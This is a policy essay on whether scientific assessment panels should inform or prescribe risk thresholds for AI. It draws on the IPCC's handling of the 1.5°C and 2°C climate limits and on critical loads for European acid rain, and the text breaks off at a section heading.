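# Scientific assessment panels on AI: informing risk thresholds or prescribing them

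## What an assessment panel does, and why evidence alone does not fix a threshold

An assessment panel is a group of scientists whom governments appoint to review existing research and report what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988. Two panels now do similar work on artificial intelligence. One produces the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in August 2025. Both follow the IPCC's norm that a panel should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that it informs decisions without recommending which one to take.

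The central warning of the *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026 by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. A government that takes this warning seriously will want to know when an AI model is too dangerous to release. The panel can describe what models do in tests and estimate what harm might follow, but research cannot settle how much harm the country should accept.

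AI policy distinguishes between capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which somebody has to act, such as the ability to enable a novice to carry out a serious cyberattack. A risk threshold is the largest probability or amount of harm that a decision-maker will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that one could limit how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause a given amount of economic damage. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that a government prohibits whatever the benefit. An example would be letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons by itself.

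Older industries have used risk thresholds for decades. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators must keep reducing risks that fall between two such limits until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

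AI has no reliable equivalent, because estimates of AI risk are so poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm and finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company mostly bases its decisions on it because abilities are easier to test than risks. Scientists can do nearly all of the tracing and estimating, but deciding how much risk is acceptable depends on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty in all of these.

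### Five steps from describing to deciding

A scale of prescription divides the range between publishing test results and banning a model into five steps. The examples below all use one invented test, in which a model tries to break into the simulated network of a power company in ten stages.

1. Report evidence. The panel writes that the best models now complete six stages, up from two a year ago, and that experts disagree about how closely the simulation resembles a real network.
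2. Name warning signs. The panel adds that a model able to complete all ten stages without help would probably put such an attack within a novice's reach.
3. Map options. The panel sets out what different goals would require: to keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 1 in 1,000, developers would have to limit ten-stage models to vetted customers, while monitoring of users would be enough for 1 in 100. It gives the cost of each.
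4. Recommend a line. The panel advises the government to stop the public release of any model that completes all ten stages.
5. Fix a binding line. The law gives the panel's threshold force, and a developer whose model completes all ten stages may not release it.

Reporting, warning and mapping leave the choice with the government. A panel that recommends a threshold has made the choice itself and hopes to persuade the government to adopt it, while a panel that sets a binding threshold does not need the government's agreement. The boundaries between these roles are less clear than the numbering suggests, because even a warning involves a choice: someone had to decide that ten stages were worth a warning and eight were not.

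Early designs for international AI bodies made roughly the same separation between scientific assessment and standard-setting. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the IPCC, to establish a scientific position on the risks and how they may be managed. A separate organisation, modelled on the international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy, would set standards and possibly monitor compliance with them. Ho and colleagues expected that even the purely scientific commission would have to resist attempts to politicise its work.

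### One set of estimates, three lines

Suppose evaluators give AI models a test of dangerous skills, scored out of 100. The panel estimates that releasing a model that scores 60 creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. For a model that scores 70, the chance is 1 in 100, or 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that nobody on the panel or in the government disputes these figures.

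A government that will accept 5 expected deaths a year has to stop both models, one that will accept 20 can allow only the model at A, and one that will accept 200 can allow both. If risk rises smoothly, tenfold for every ten points, then the expected deaths a year at score *s* are 10 × 10^((*s* − 60)/10), and the three governments should set their thresholds at 57, 63 and 73. The 16-point spread comes entirely from what each government will tolerate, so more testing would not reduce it.

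Even the choice of unit involves a value judgment. Counting expected deaths treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to ten certain deaths, though many people would regard the first as worse. Safety regulators often avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each size of accident. Benefits also affect which risks are acceptable. A government that expects the model at B to save 500 lives a year through faster drug research may tolerate 200 expected deaths when it would otherwise have refused 20.

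If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 100 expected deaths at A, and from 10 to 1,000 at B. Each line then becomes a band 20 points wide.

| Expected deaths accepted per year | Line if the estimates are right | Line if the true risk is ten times higher | Line if the true risk is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57 | 47 | 67 |
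| 20 | 63 | 53 | 73 |
| 200 | 73 | 63 | 83 |

A model that scores 65 could fall on either side of the line for all three governments. Better research would narrow the bands, so it is worth funding, but the gaps between the rows would remain. In the meantime, each government also has to choose which column to use. Using the cautious column would hold back some harmless models, while using the permissive one would let through some harmful ones. Waiting for better estimates is also a choice. Governments that act early must rely on weak evidence, but strong evidence may come too late to be useful, a problem researchers call the evidence dilemma.

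### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers of science call the problem with the columns inductive risk, which is the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim. Because of this risk, deciding how much proof to require is partly a value judgment. If this argument is sound, it applies to the panel as well as to ministers choosing a column, and the panel's own findings will also involve value judgments.

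The usual starting point is Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), which takes as its premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anybody had thought of the problem in that form.

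An AI panel is in the same position whenever it has to state whether current models can help a novice attack a power grid. If it wrongly says they can, the public may lose a useful product, but the opposite error may do far more harm. The panel needs a standard of proof, which on Rudner's account it cannot derive from the data. Rudner asks scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, since otherwise they will make them unconsciously and haphazardly.

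Defenders of value-free science accept that values have a place in research. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes the ideal as allowing non-scientific values to guide the choice of topic but not to influence the assessment of evidence. Under this ideal, a panel may study cyberattacks before job losses because it cares more about cyberattacks, but that concern must not affect how it judges the evidence. Rudner's argument threatens this ideal because it concerns the assessment of evidence.

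In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let whoever acts on a hypothesis decide whether it is probable enough. He pointed out that one finding serves many users. A batch of polio vaccine might go to a physician for children or to a veterinarian for animals. They need different degrees of confidence that it contains no active virus, so a single verdict of "safe" cannot suit both. Leaving the decision to users is attractive for a panel that answers to many governments. The panel reports 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B, and each government applies its own tolerance.

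Rudner had tried to answer this objection in advance. He argued that reporting a probability of 1 in 1,000 means accepting the hypothesis that this is the probability, so the scientist must still decide how sure is sure enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that a probability is a degree of belief, which a scientist simply has without needing to accept anything further. That seems a fair reply for a lone scientist, but it works less well for a committee. Forty experts each have their own degree of belief, and their report needs a number or a range that all of them will sign.

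Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, applied it to the judgments scientists make before they calculate a probability. One of her cases was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, where pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours lowers the risk of missing a danger but raises the risk of a false alarm, and the choice changes the final figure. AI testing involves many similar judgments. Evaluators have to decide whether a model passes if it finishes the attack after one hint, and whether a model that refuses the task lacks the skill or only needs more coaxing. These decisions have already shaped a result such as "six stages out of ten" when it reaches a panel.

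In Douglas's account, values may help settle how much evidence is enough, but they may not replace evidence. A panel member who dreads a catastrophe may ask for stronger proof that a model is safe, but may not raise the risk estimate to alarm ministers. A panel should therefore disclose how it treated borderline cases and how much the result would change if it had treated them differently.

Gregor Betz, defending the value-free ideal in 2013, thought scientists could do better by hedging than by disclosing. If "10 expected deaths a year" is open to doubt, the panel can write "between 1 and 100, on these assumptions". A weak enough claim is beyond reasonable doubt, so scientists can assert it without weighing the consequences of error, as everyone does with everyday certainties. This is good advice, and careful panels follow something like it, but the table shows its drawback. A government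 that will accept 20 expected deaths learns from the hedged ranges only that the models at A and B each may or may not be acceptable. When honest ranges are as wide as they are for AI, a panel's hedged report can be true and still give the government little help.

Rudner and Douglas have the stronger argument about findings, at least for a committee that must publish a single text, but this does not mean that a panel should recommend a threshold. A panel can decide openly how to count a borderline test run and how wide to draw a range, and it can defend those judgments on technical grounds. Whether 20 deaths a year are acceptable for the sake of a product is a larger judgment, and expertise in machine learning does not specially qualify anyone to make it. Still, a panel cannot claim to have kept values out of its report simply because it recommends nothing.

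### Who draws the lines now

AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

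The commitments are voluntary, and they let each company choose whether to define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Home governments are among the "trusted actors" who should give input "as appropriate". The text does not mention a scientific panel. According to the UK government, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

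Companies have since published many frameworks, but not all of the signatories have done so. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the independent evaluation group METR. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54% on that assessment, three times the median. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records fuller frameworks from five big developers, but these frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides.

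The industry describes a threshold in milder terms than the Seoul promise does. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes it as the point at which a model's potential risks call for deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies defined capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept. In the invented test, this is like a company announcing a line at 63 without saying that it has accepted 20 deaths a year.

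Companies also decide what to do when a model worries them, and they can rewrite their frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was restricting its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's framework went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 by November.

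Governments have cautiously begun to take a share in setting thresholds. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The European Union's AI Act sets its own threshold, measured in the computing power used to train a model. In Washington the arrangements are voluntary. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, describes a scheme under which companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, with a threshold that is classified. In September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026)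 concluded in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes industry self-regulation the official response to a run of safety failures.

By late 2026 some developers were asking for common rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposed shared safety standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The commentator Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but "sufficient" leaves open the same question as the three governments'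 lines.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, would have the government, rather than companies, set hazard levels for AI. The national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set these levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and specify the safeguards for each. Koessler and colleagues had also called regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, while urging companies to start experimenting with their own.

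## The IPCC and the 1.5°C and 2°C limits

The best-known risk threshold in world politics is in the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The IPCC assembled most of the evidence that governments cite for these limits, but it has never recommended either one, and its own rules would not allow it to. Many people nevertheless mistake the limits for scientific findings.

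### Where the norm came from

The IPCC was at first free to recommend policy. In 1988 the UN asked the new panel for a "comprehensive review and recommendations" (quoted in Bommasani 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). During the first assessment, which ended in 1990, one of the panel's working groups openly debated what governments should do. Several developing countries objected. Scientists from rich countries outnumbered everyone else on the panel, and the developing countries feared that the West would use it to dictate climate policy. The UN therefore set up a separate committee in 1990 to negotiate a treaty, and the IPCC moved back towards assessing research. So the norm against prescribing policy arose at least partly to protect weaker countries, and only partly from a theory about what science can establish.

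The governing principles of the IPCC (1998) require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. In a better-known statement from February 2010, the IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. The two wordings are not equivalent, because a panel can show that one policy is cheaper and more effective than another without prescribing either, but supporters of the worse policy are unlikely to consider the panel neutral.

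### Who writes, who reviews, who approves

Governments decide whether to commission a report, and they approve its outline. Governments and other organisations then nominate scientists to write it. Experts review the drafts first, then experts and governments together, and finally governments alone.

In the last stage, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), governments only "accept" the long underlying chapters, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced. But to "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that ministers and journalists actually read, they must agree on every line with the scientists in the room.

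*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes how an IPCC approval session works. It usually lasts a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the report's authors on a podium, and follow the edits on a screen. A delegate who dislikes a sentence will typically argue that it is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant to policy or policy-prescriptive. The authors check any new wording against their chapters. If the argument drags on, the parties move to a side room or huddle at the back of the hall. The sentence passes once nobody else asks to speak.

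Governments and authors each have a partial veto. Governments can hardly rewrite a finding against its authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism, but they can agree to delete it. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 report, recalled that delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign.

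### A treaty against danger, without a number

The 1992 climate convention commits governments to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It adds that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should not be threatened and economic development should be able to continue. It does not specify the concentration or temperature at which interference becomes dangerous.

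A few years later, governments brought the problem to the IPCC. For its third assessment, the panel addressed nine questions based on their submissions (IPCC, 2001). The first was what scientific, technical and economic analysis could contribute to determining what is dangerous, and governments did not ask the scientists to name the level themselves.

The synthesis volume of the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001) states that science can supply essential information and evidence, but that decisions about danger "are value judgments determined through socio-political processes". An IPCC draft had made much the same point more bluntly, with an "in the end" that the approved version lacks. The approved version also lists uncertainties and risk among the things that decision-makers take into account. As a practical reason, the volume adds that what is dangerous varies by region, because both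 the effects of warming and the capacity to adapt differ, so a low-lying island and a cold inland country could accept every projection in the report and still set limits a degree apart.

### A diagram that shades instead of dividing

The 2001 assessment also contained the panel's most influential attempt to inform a threshold without setting one. Its authors sorted the risks of warming into five "reasons for concern":

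- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs and indigenous communities
- extreme weather
- the uneven distribution of damage, which falls more heavily on developing countries
- the total damage worldwide
- large abrupt events, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet

The accompanying diagram, nicknamed "burning embers", has one vertical bar for each reason, set against a scale of rising global temperature. The bars shade from white through yellow to red.

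*Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, traces how scientists made the IPCC's burning embers diagram, which uses colour to show how risk rises with warming. The scientists read the literature, debated at their meetings and agreed by consensus where each colour should begin, but did not document the process systematically. They left out green because it might suggest that some amount of warming was safe. They also blurred the boundaries between colours and warned that the temperatures were approximate indicators and "not intended to define absolute thresholds".

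The next assessment, in 2007, listed seven criteria for judging which impacts deserve concern, including their size, timing and reversibility. It applied six and left the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers. This is an honest attempt to find the boundary, but the other criteria also involve values. In the 2014 version of the diagram, yellow began where scientists could detect effects and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence, which is close to a factual test. Red stood for severe and widespread harm, and calling harm "severe" is a judgment, as was classifying the borderline slides in Douglas's dioxin case. On the scale of prescription, the diagram is at the level of naming warning signs, because it shows where experts begin to worry but leaves readers to decide how much risk to accept.

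Reviewers still disagreed about how far the IPCC should go in judging what is dangerous. A US government reviewer of the 2001 draft thought that even implying there was enough evidence to make that judgment came close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought the diagram was far too conservative about where danger might begin. During the 2007 round, a US reviewer thought the chapter was so normative that it verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage much more closely with 2°C, which was by then a political target.

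The 2007 reports appeared without an updated diagram. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–17 November 2007* (2007) records that at the approval session in Valencia, Belgium suggested adding new figures on the reasons for concern, the United States and Saudi Arabia urged brevity, and a separate group met to settle the text. Grist relayed an account that the diagram's main opponents were officials from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The approved summary still stated in words that the reasons for concern had grown stronger. The scientists published the updated diagram in a journal in 2009, and an ember diagram returned to the policymakers' summary in 2014.

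### How 2°C became official

The 2°C figure has a separate and rather casual history. In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus observed that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He used this as a rough standard and called his method for setting it deeply unsatisfactory. In 1990 an international advisory group working with the Stockholm Environment Institute described 2°C as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. The German government's advisory council on global change endorsed a 2°C limit in 1995, and the European Union's environment ministers adopted one in 1996.

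Scientists recommended 2°C through bodies that, unlike the IPCC, were free to make recommendations. The IPCC supplied growing evidence about what happens at different temperatures. Ministers chose the limit, and 2°C suited them because it was a round number, lower than the warming that emissions were heading towards, and high enough to look achievable.

In the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009, a group of leaders recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The IPCC had not expressed this view in any report. The phrase let governments present a political bargain as deference to experts, and the IPCC's caution about value judgments did not prevent this. A year later in Cancún, the members of the UN climate convention formally adopted the 2°C goal. Small island states had pressed for 1.5°C, which they considered necessary for their survival, and the members also promised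 to review whether 2°C was strict enough.

That review included a structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015 at which more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors, answered delegates' questions. Its two facilitators, one of whom had been an IPCC lead author, wrote the final report. They considered it inadequate to treat 2°C as a "guardrail" up to which warming is safe, and preferred to see it as a defence line, with less warming being better. They admitted that the science on 1.5°C was less robust, but still advised pushing the line as low as possible.

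This recommends a limit, or comes very close to doing so. The dialogue drew on much the same evidence as the IPCC's 2014 assessment, but its report went further for two reasons. Governments had asked whether their own goal was adequate, which is hard to answer without some judgment of what is acceptable, and the facilitators did not need 195 governments to approve each sentence.

In Paris in December 2015, governments combined the two limits, with 2°C as the firmer commitment and 1.5°C as the aspiration. Zommers and colleagues write that IPCC findings informed the goal by indicating increasingly high risks and limited capacity to adapt beyond 1.5 or 2°C. The findings did inform the goal, but they do not explain why governments chose those two numbers. The evidence showed more harm at 2°C than at 1.5°C, as it would have shown more at 1.5°C than at 1°C. Governments chose them because the island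 states persisted and because they wanted a universal agreement.

### The special report on 1.5°C

The decision that adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on the emission pathways that would avoid more. The IPCC's thorough assessment of 1.5°C came three years after governments chose that limit, so it could not have been the basis for their choice.

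The report had 91 authors and more than 6,000 references, and its drafts attracted about 42,000 comments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018). The authors estimated that human activity had already caused about 1°C of warming and that, at the current rate, the world would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Their main comparisons were these:

| | 1.5°C | 2°C |
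|---|---|---|
| Cut in net CO₂ emissions by 2030, compared with 2010 | about 45% | about 25% |
| Net-zero CO₂ emissions | around 2050 | around 2070 |
| Decline of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | more than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | about one a century | at least one a decade |
| Insect species studied that lose over half their range | 6% | 18% |

The emissions figures are conditional. They describe what typically happens in computer models that keep warming to each limit, with little or no overshoot in the case of 1.5°C. A government that finds a 45% cut too costly can reject the goal without disputing the report. The IPCC (2018) press release was also conditional, stating that the lower limit would require "rapid, far-reaching and unprecedented changes in all aspects of society". Another sentence in the release mentioned clear benefits to people and ecosystems, and suggested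 that the lower limit could go hand in hand with a more equitable society. That sentence is defensible on the evidence, but its wording suggests that the IPCC favoured the lower limit.

Newspapers turned the 2030 figure into a deadline, with twelve years left to prevent catastrophe. Asayama (2021) criticises this way of thinking about temperature thresholds, carbon budgets and deadlines because it treats a limit as a point of no return and narrows people's sense of what future is possible. *Global Warming of 1.5°C* set no such deadline, and its table of risks shows damage increasing steadily on both sides of 1.5°C. But people outside a panel tend to repeat its conditional findings without the condition, especially when governments have already endorsed the goal. Governments have not yet given AI panels a shared goal of this kind to work back from.

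### "Policy-prescriptive" as an objection

Because a summary must not prescribe, any delegate can object that a sentence is prescriptive. The objection is easy to make and hard to refute, since the IPCC has never defined exactly where relevance ends and prescription begins. It can also be sincere. When governments discussed a 2014 version of the embers diagram, the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines so that the figure would look scientifically neutral, and neither country was trying to obstruct climate policy.

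This objection and several others came up at the session that approved the 1.5°C report, held in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. More than 500 people from over 130 countries attended, and governments had already submitted over 3,600 comments on the draft summary. Saudi Arabia opened by asking for a general statement about gaps in knowledge, with support from the United States, China and Belgium. The EU replied that a blanket qualifier in the introduction would be unusual for an IPCC report. Jim Skea, a co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, found a compromise, which was to add one sentence noting that each section identifies the gaps relevant to it.

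A paragraph on extreme weather, which linked changes already observed during half a degree of warming to what another half a degree might bring, was harder to agree on. Saudi Arabia objected that the report's mandate was 1.5°C, not recent decades. Several African countries and Nicaragua wanted the paragraph to mention drought, but an author answered that there was too little research on that point to assess. By Wednesday the draft no longer included examples of extreme weather. Saudi Arabia still preferred to delete the whole paragraph, complaining that it relied mainly on a single source.

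The summary states that the national pledges countries had made under the Paris Agreement would not, as they stood, limit warming to 1.5°C. This is a calculated result and contains no advice. But according to Third World Network, after the summary was adopted Saudi Arabia recorded substantial disagreement with any mention of the pledges, arguing that IPCC products "should be policy neutral, not policy prescriptive" and that countries were still negotiating guidance on pledges elsewhere. The sentence stayed in the summary. A finding that current policy misses its stated goal is among the most useful things a panel can tell the public, but, as this objection suggests, the government concerned may take it as an instruction.

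Governments have had more success on other occasions. In 2014 they fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on whether the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both of which touched on ongoing negotiations. The approved summary omitted the graph, and some frustrated authors said it had become a summary by policymakers. After the 2023 session, EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* summary reported that Saudi resistance had kept out a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of the climate crisis.

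These vivid cases may give a distorted picture of the process. Government review and approval usually lengthen summaries, by 17 to 53% across recent assessment reports, and De Pryck and Hulme judge that most government comments improve clarity. The deleted findings remain in the underlying chapters. The damage is concentrated in the summary's most politically useful lines, such as those on who emits how much and which agreements failed.

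### Is neutrality the right promise?

The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown think the IPCC is partly responsible for this trouble. *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (2017) criticizes the panel's description of its reports as policy-relevant, policy-neutral and never policy-prescriptive. It concludes that the claim to neutrality is extremely misleading, and that misunderstandings of it have damaged the panel's work and image. Havstad and Brown say the IPCC does not tell governments what to do, but does tell them that something needs to be done and that they have a range of options. Someone who expected neutrality in the ordinary sense will see this as a broken promise, and critics have accused the panel of activism.

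Havstad and Brown look for a reading of "neutral" that the IPCC could defend and that matches what it does. They do not want the panel to start prescribing, and they advise future scientific advisers to choose carefully how they present their aims. This advice seems right. Although a panel can truthfully promise to leave the choice to governments, it cannot promise that its findings will favour nobody, and an assessment that favoured nobody would be of little use.

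A related criticism is that avoiding recommendations can lead a panel to make one by accident. New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* summarises work by Pollitt and colleagues on the economic models behind IPCC scenarios. Nearly all of these models assume that a single global carbon price is the efficient policy and that any departure from it wastes money. A finance minister will read this assumption as policy advice, even if modellers regard it as a neutral baseline.

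The economist Richard Tol makes a different criticism, that the panel is reluctant to judge whether policies have worked. Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, argues that governments tolerate criticism of their plans far better than criticism of their record. One of his examples is the draft 2014 summary, which clearly explained why talks on legally binding emission targets were likely to fail. Delegates removed the explanation. A few months later, in Lima, negotiators gave up on binding targets.

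Tol also compares forecasts with results. He takes 24 models from the panel's scenario database and calculates how much each model projects emissions will fall per dollar of carbon tax. Three studies of real carbon prices found a cut of about 0.12% per dollar, and 21 of the 24 models project a larger cut. Two other studies found larger effects, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, IPCC reports have made climate policy look easier than it is, and the IPCC will be slow to notice because it is reluctant to evaluate past policies.

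Tol is personally involved, having served as an IPCC author, and remarks that the organisation has a long history of ignoring him. He also concedes that a chapter of the latest assessment did conclude that most carbon-pricing schemes had reduced emissions. His strongest point is that the officials who approve the summary often have a conflict of interest, because they represent the ministries that ran the policies. He would therefore hand control of the panel to the parts of government closest to academia, such as research funders or national academies. He would still keep the panel, because without a common base of knowledge negotiators would argue about facts as well as actions.

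That concession is close to the main defence of the norm. Governments that have approved a text line by line find it awkward to dispute later, and De Pryck and Hulme regard approval as one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high standing among policymakers. No oil exporter would approve an instruction to stop exporting oil. *Climatic clarity*, an article in Prospect, similarly argues that the panel can keep attracting the best scientists only if it stays out of policy.

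The defence is partly right. Restraint has helped to produce an account of the science that countries with opposed interests have all approved, which is rare, but approval has committed them to little. After approving the 1.5°C summary, the United States stated for the record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let the climate convention "welcome" the report.

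### The norm in the current cycle

The IPCC is now working on its seventh assessment, and the disputes have moved from wording to timing. In Hangzhou in February 2025, governments agreed on outlines for the three main volumes but not on when to publish them. Many wanted the reports ready for 2028, when the Paris Agreement's members next take stock of their collective progress. Others, including Saudi Arabia and India, resisted the faster schedule, arguing in part that it would disadvantage researchers in developing countries. Governments again failed to agree on a schedule in Lima that October. Even a neutral report can lose much of its relevance if it is published a year after the decision it should inform.

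The United States sent no delegation to Hangzhou, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from both the IPCC and the climate convention. By then, American universities had formed an alliance to nominate authors without the government. The withdrawal weakens the claim that avoiding recommendations keeps governments involved, at least when a government rejects the whole subject. It does not show that recommendations would have worked better, and almost every other country has stayed.

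The seventh assessment will also have to address a limit that the world is about to exceed. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels, the first calendar year above 1.5°C. The Paris goal refers to a long-term average, so one year does not breach it, but Tol expected a breach by the end of the decade and doubted that the IPCC could speak frankly about it. The IPCC will have to explain why governments missed a target they had chosen, and those governments must approve the wording.

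## Acid rain in Europe: scientists set the damage limits, ministers chose how far to go

Scientists who studied acid rain published numerical damage limits for forests and lakes all over Europe because governments asked for them. The governments then decided how close to those limits they would try to get. The IPCC, by contrast, has never stated how much warming is safe.

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia, mostly from power stations, vehicles and farms, dissolve in cloud water. In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén blamed Europe's growing sulphur emissions for the rising acidity of rain and lakes. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) recounts the ten-year effort to check his claim. By 1977 a project involving 11 countries had confirmed that sulphur travels long distances, and its researchers had drawn up "blame matrices",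 tables of how much pollution each country sends to each of the others. In 1979 governments from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution.

In a 1985 protocol, governments set their first joint target, a 30% cut in sulphur emissions, with little scientific basis. The United States and the United Kingdom had objected that no research justified the figure. *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* (Hov and Grennfelt, 2025) cites a Swedish negotiator's view that the Soviet bloc came round to the target for tactical Cold War reasons, while NATO was quarrelling over American missiles in Germany. Industry and negotiators wanted a sounder basis for the next round, and in 1988 the convention's governing body decided that new talks on sulphur and nitrogen should start from critical loads.

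### A limit for each forest and lake

A critical load is the largest amount of a pollutant that can fall on a sensitive ecosystem each year without significantly harming it, as far as anyone knows. It depends mainly on the soil. Soil derived from limestone neutralises acid readily, while soil derived from granite does not.

Jean-Paul Hettelingh and colleagues, who coordinated the mapping from a Dutch institute, explained the calculation in a 1994 conference volume, Raitio and Kilponen's *Critical Loads and Critical Limit Values*. Researchers first chose a chemical sign of coming damage. Acid releases aluminium from soil, and dissolved aluminium harms tree roots and fish, so one criterion was that the water in forest soil should contain at least as much calcium, magnesium and similar nutrients as aluminium. The researchers then compared the acid arriving each year with what the soil could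 neutralise, and calculated the critical load, which is the deposition at which the soil chemistry would eventually settle exactly at the criterion.

National experts did this with local data, and the Dutch centre filled the gaps from European databases. The maps divided Europe into squares 150 km across. Because one square can contain many lakes and forests, the centre assigned each square the load that would protect about 95% of them. The most sensitive squares, largely in northern Europe, could take no more than 200 acid equivalents (a unit of acidifying power) per hectare per year, while parts of southern Europe could take over 1,000.

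### From a level of ambition to national ceilings

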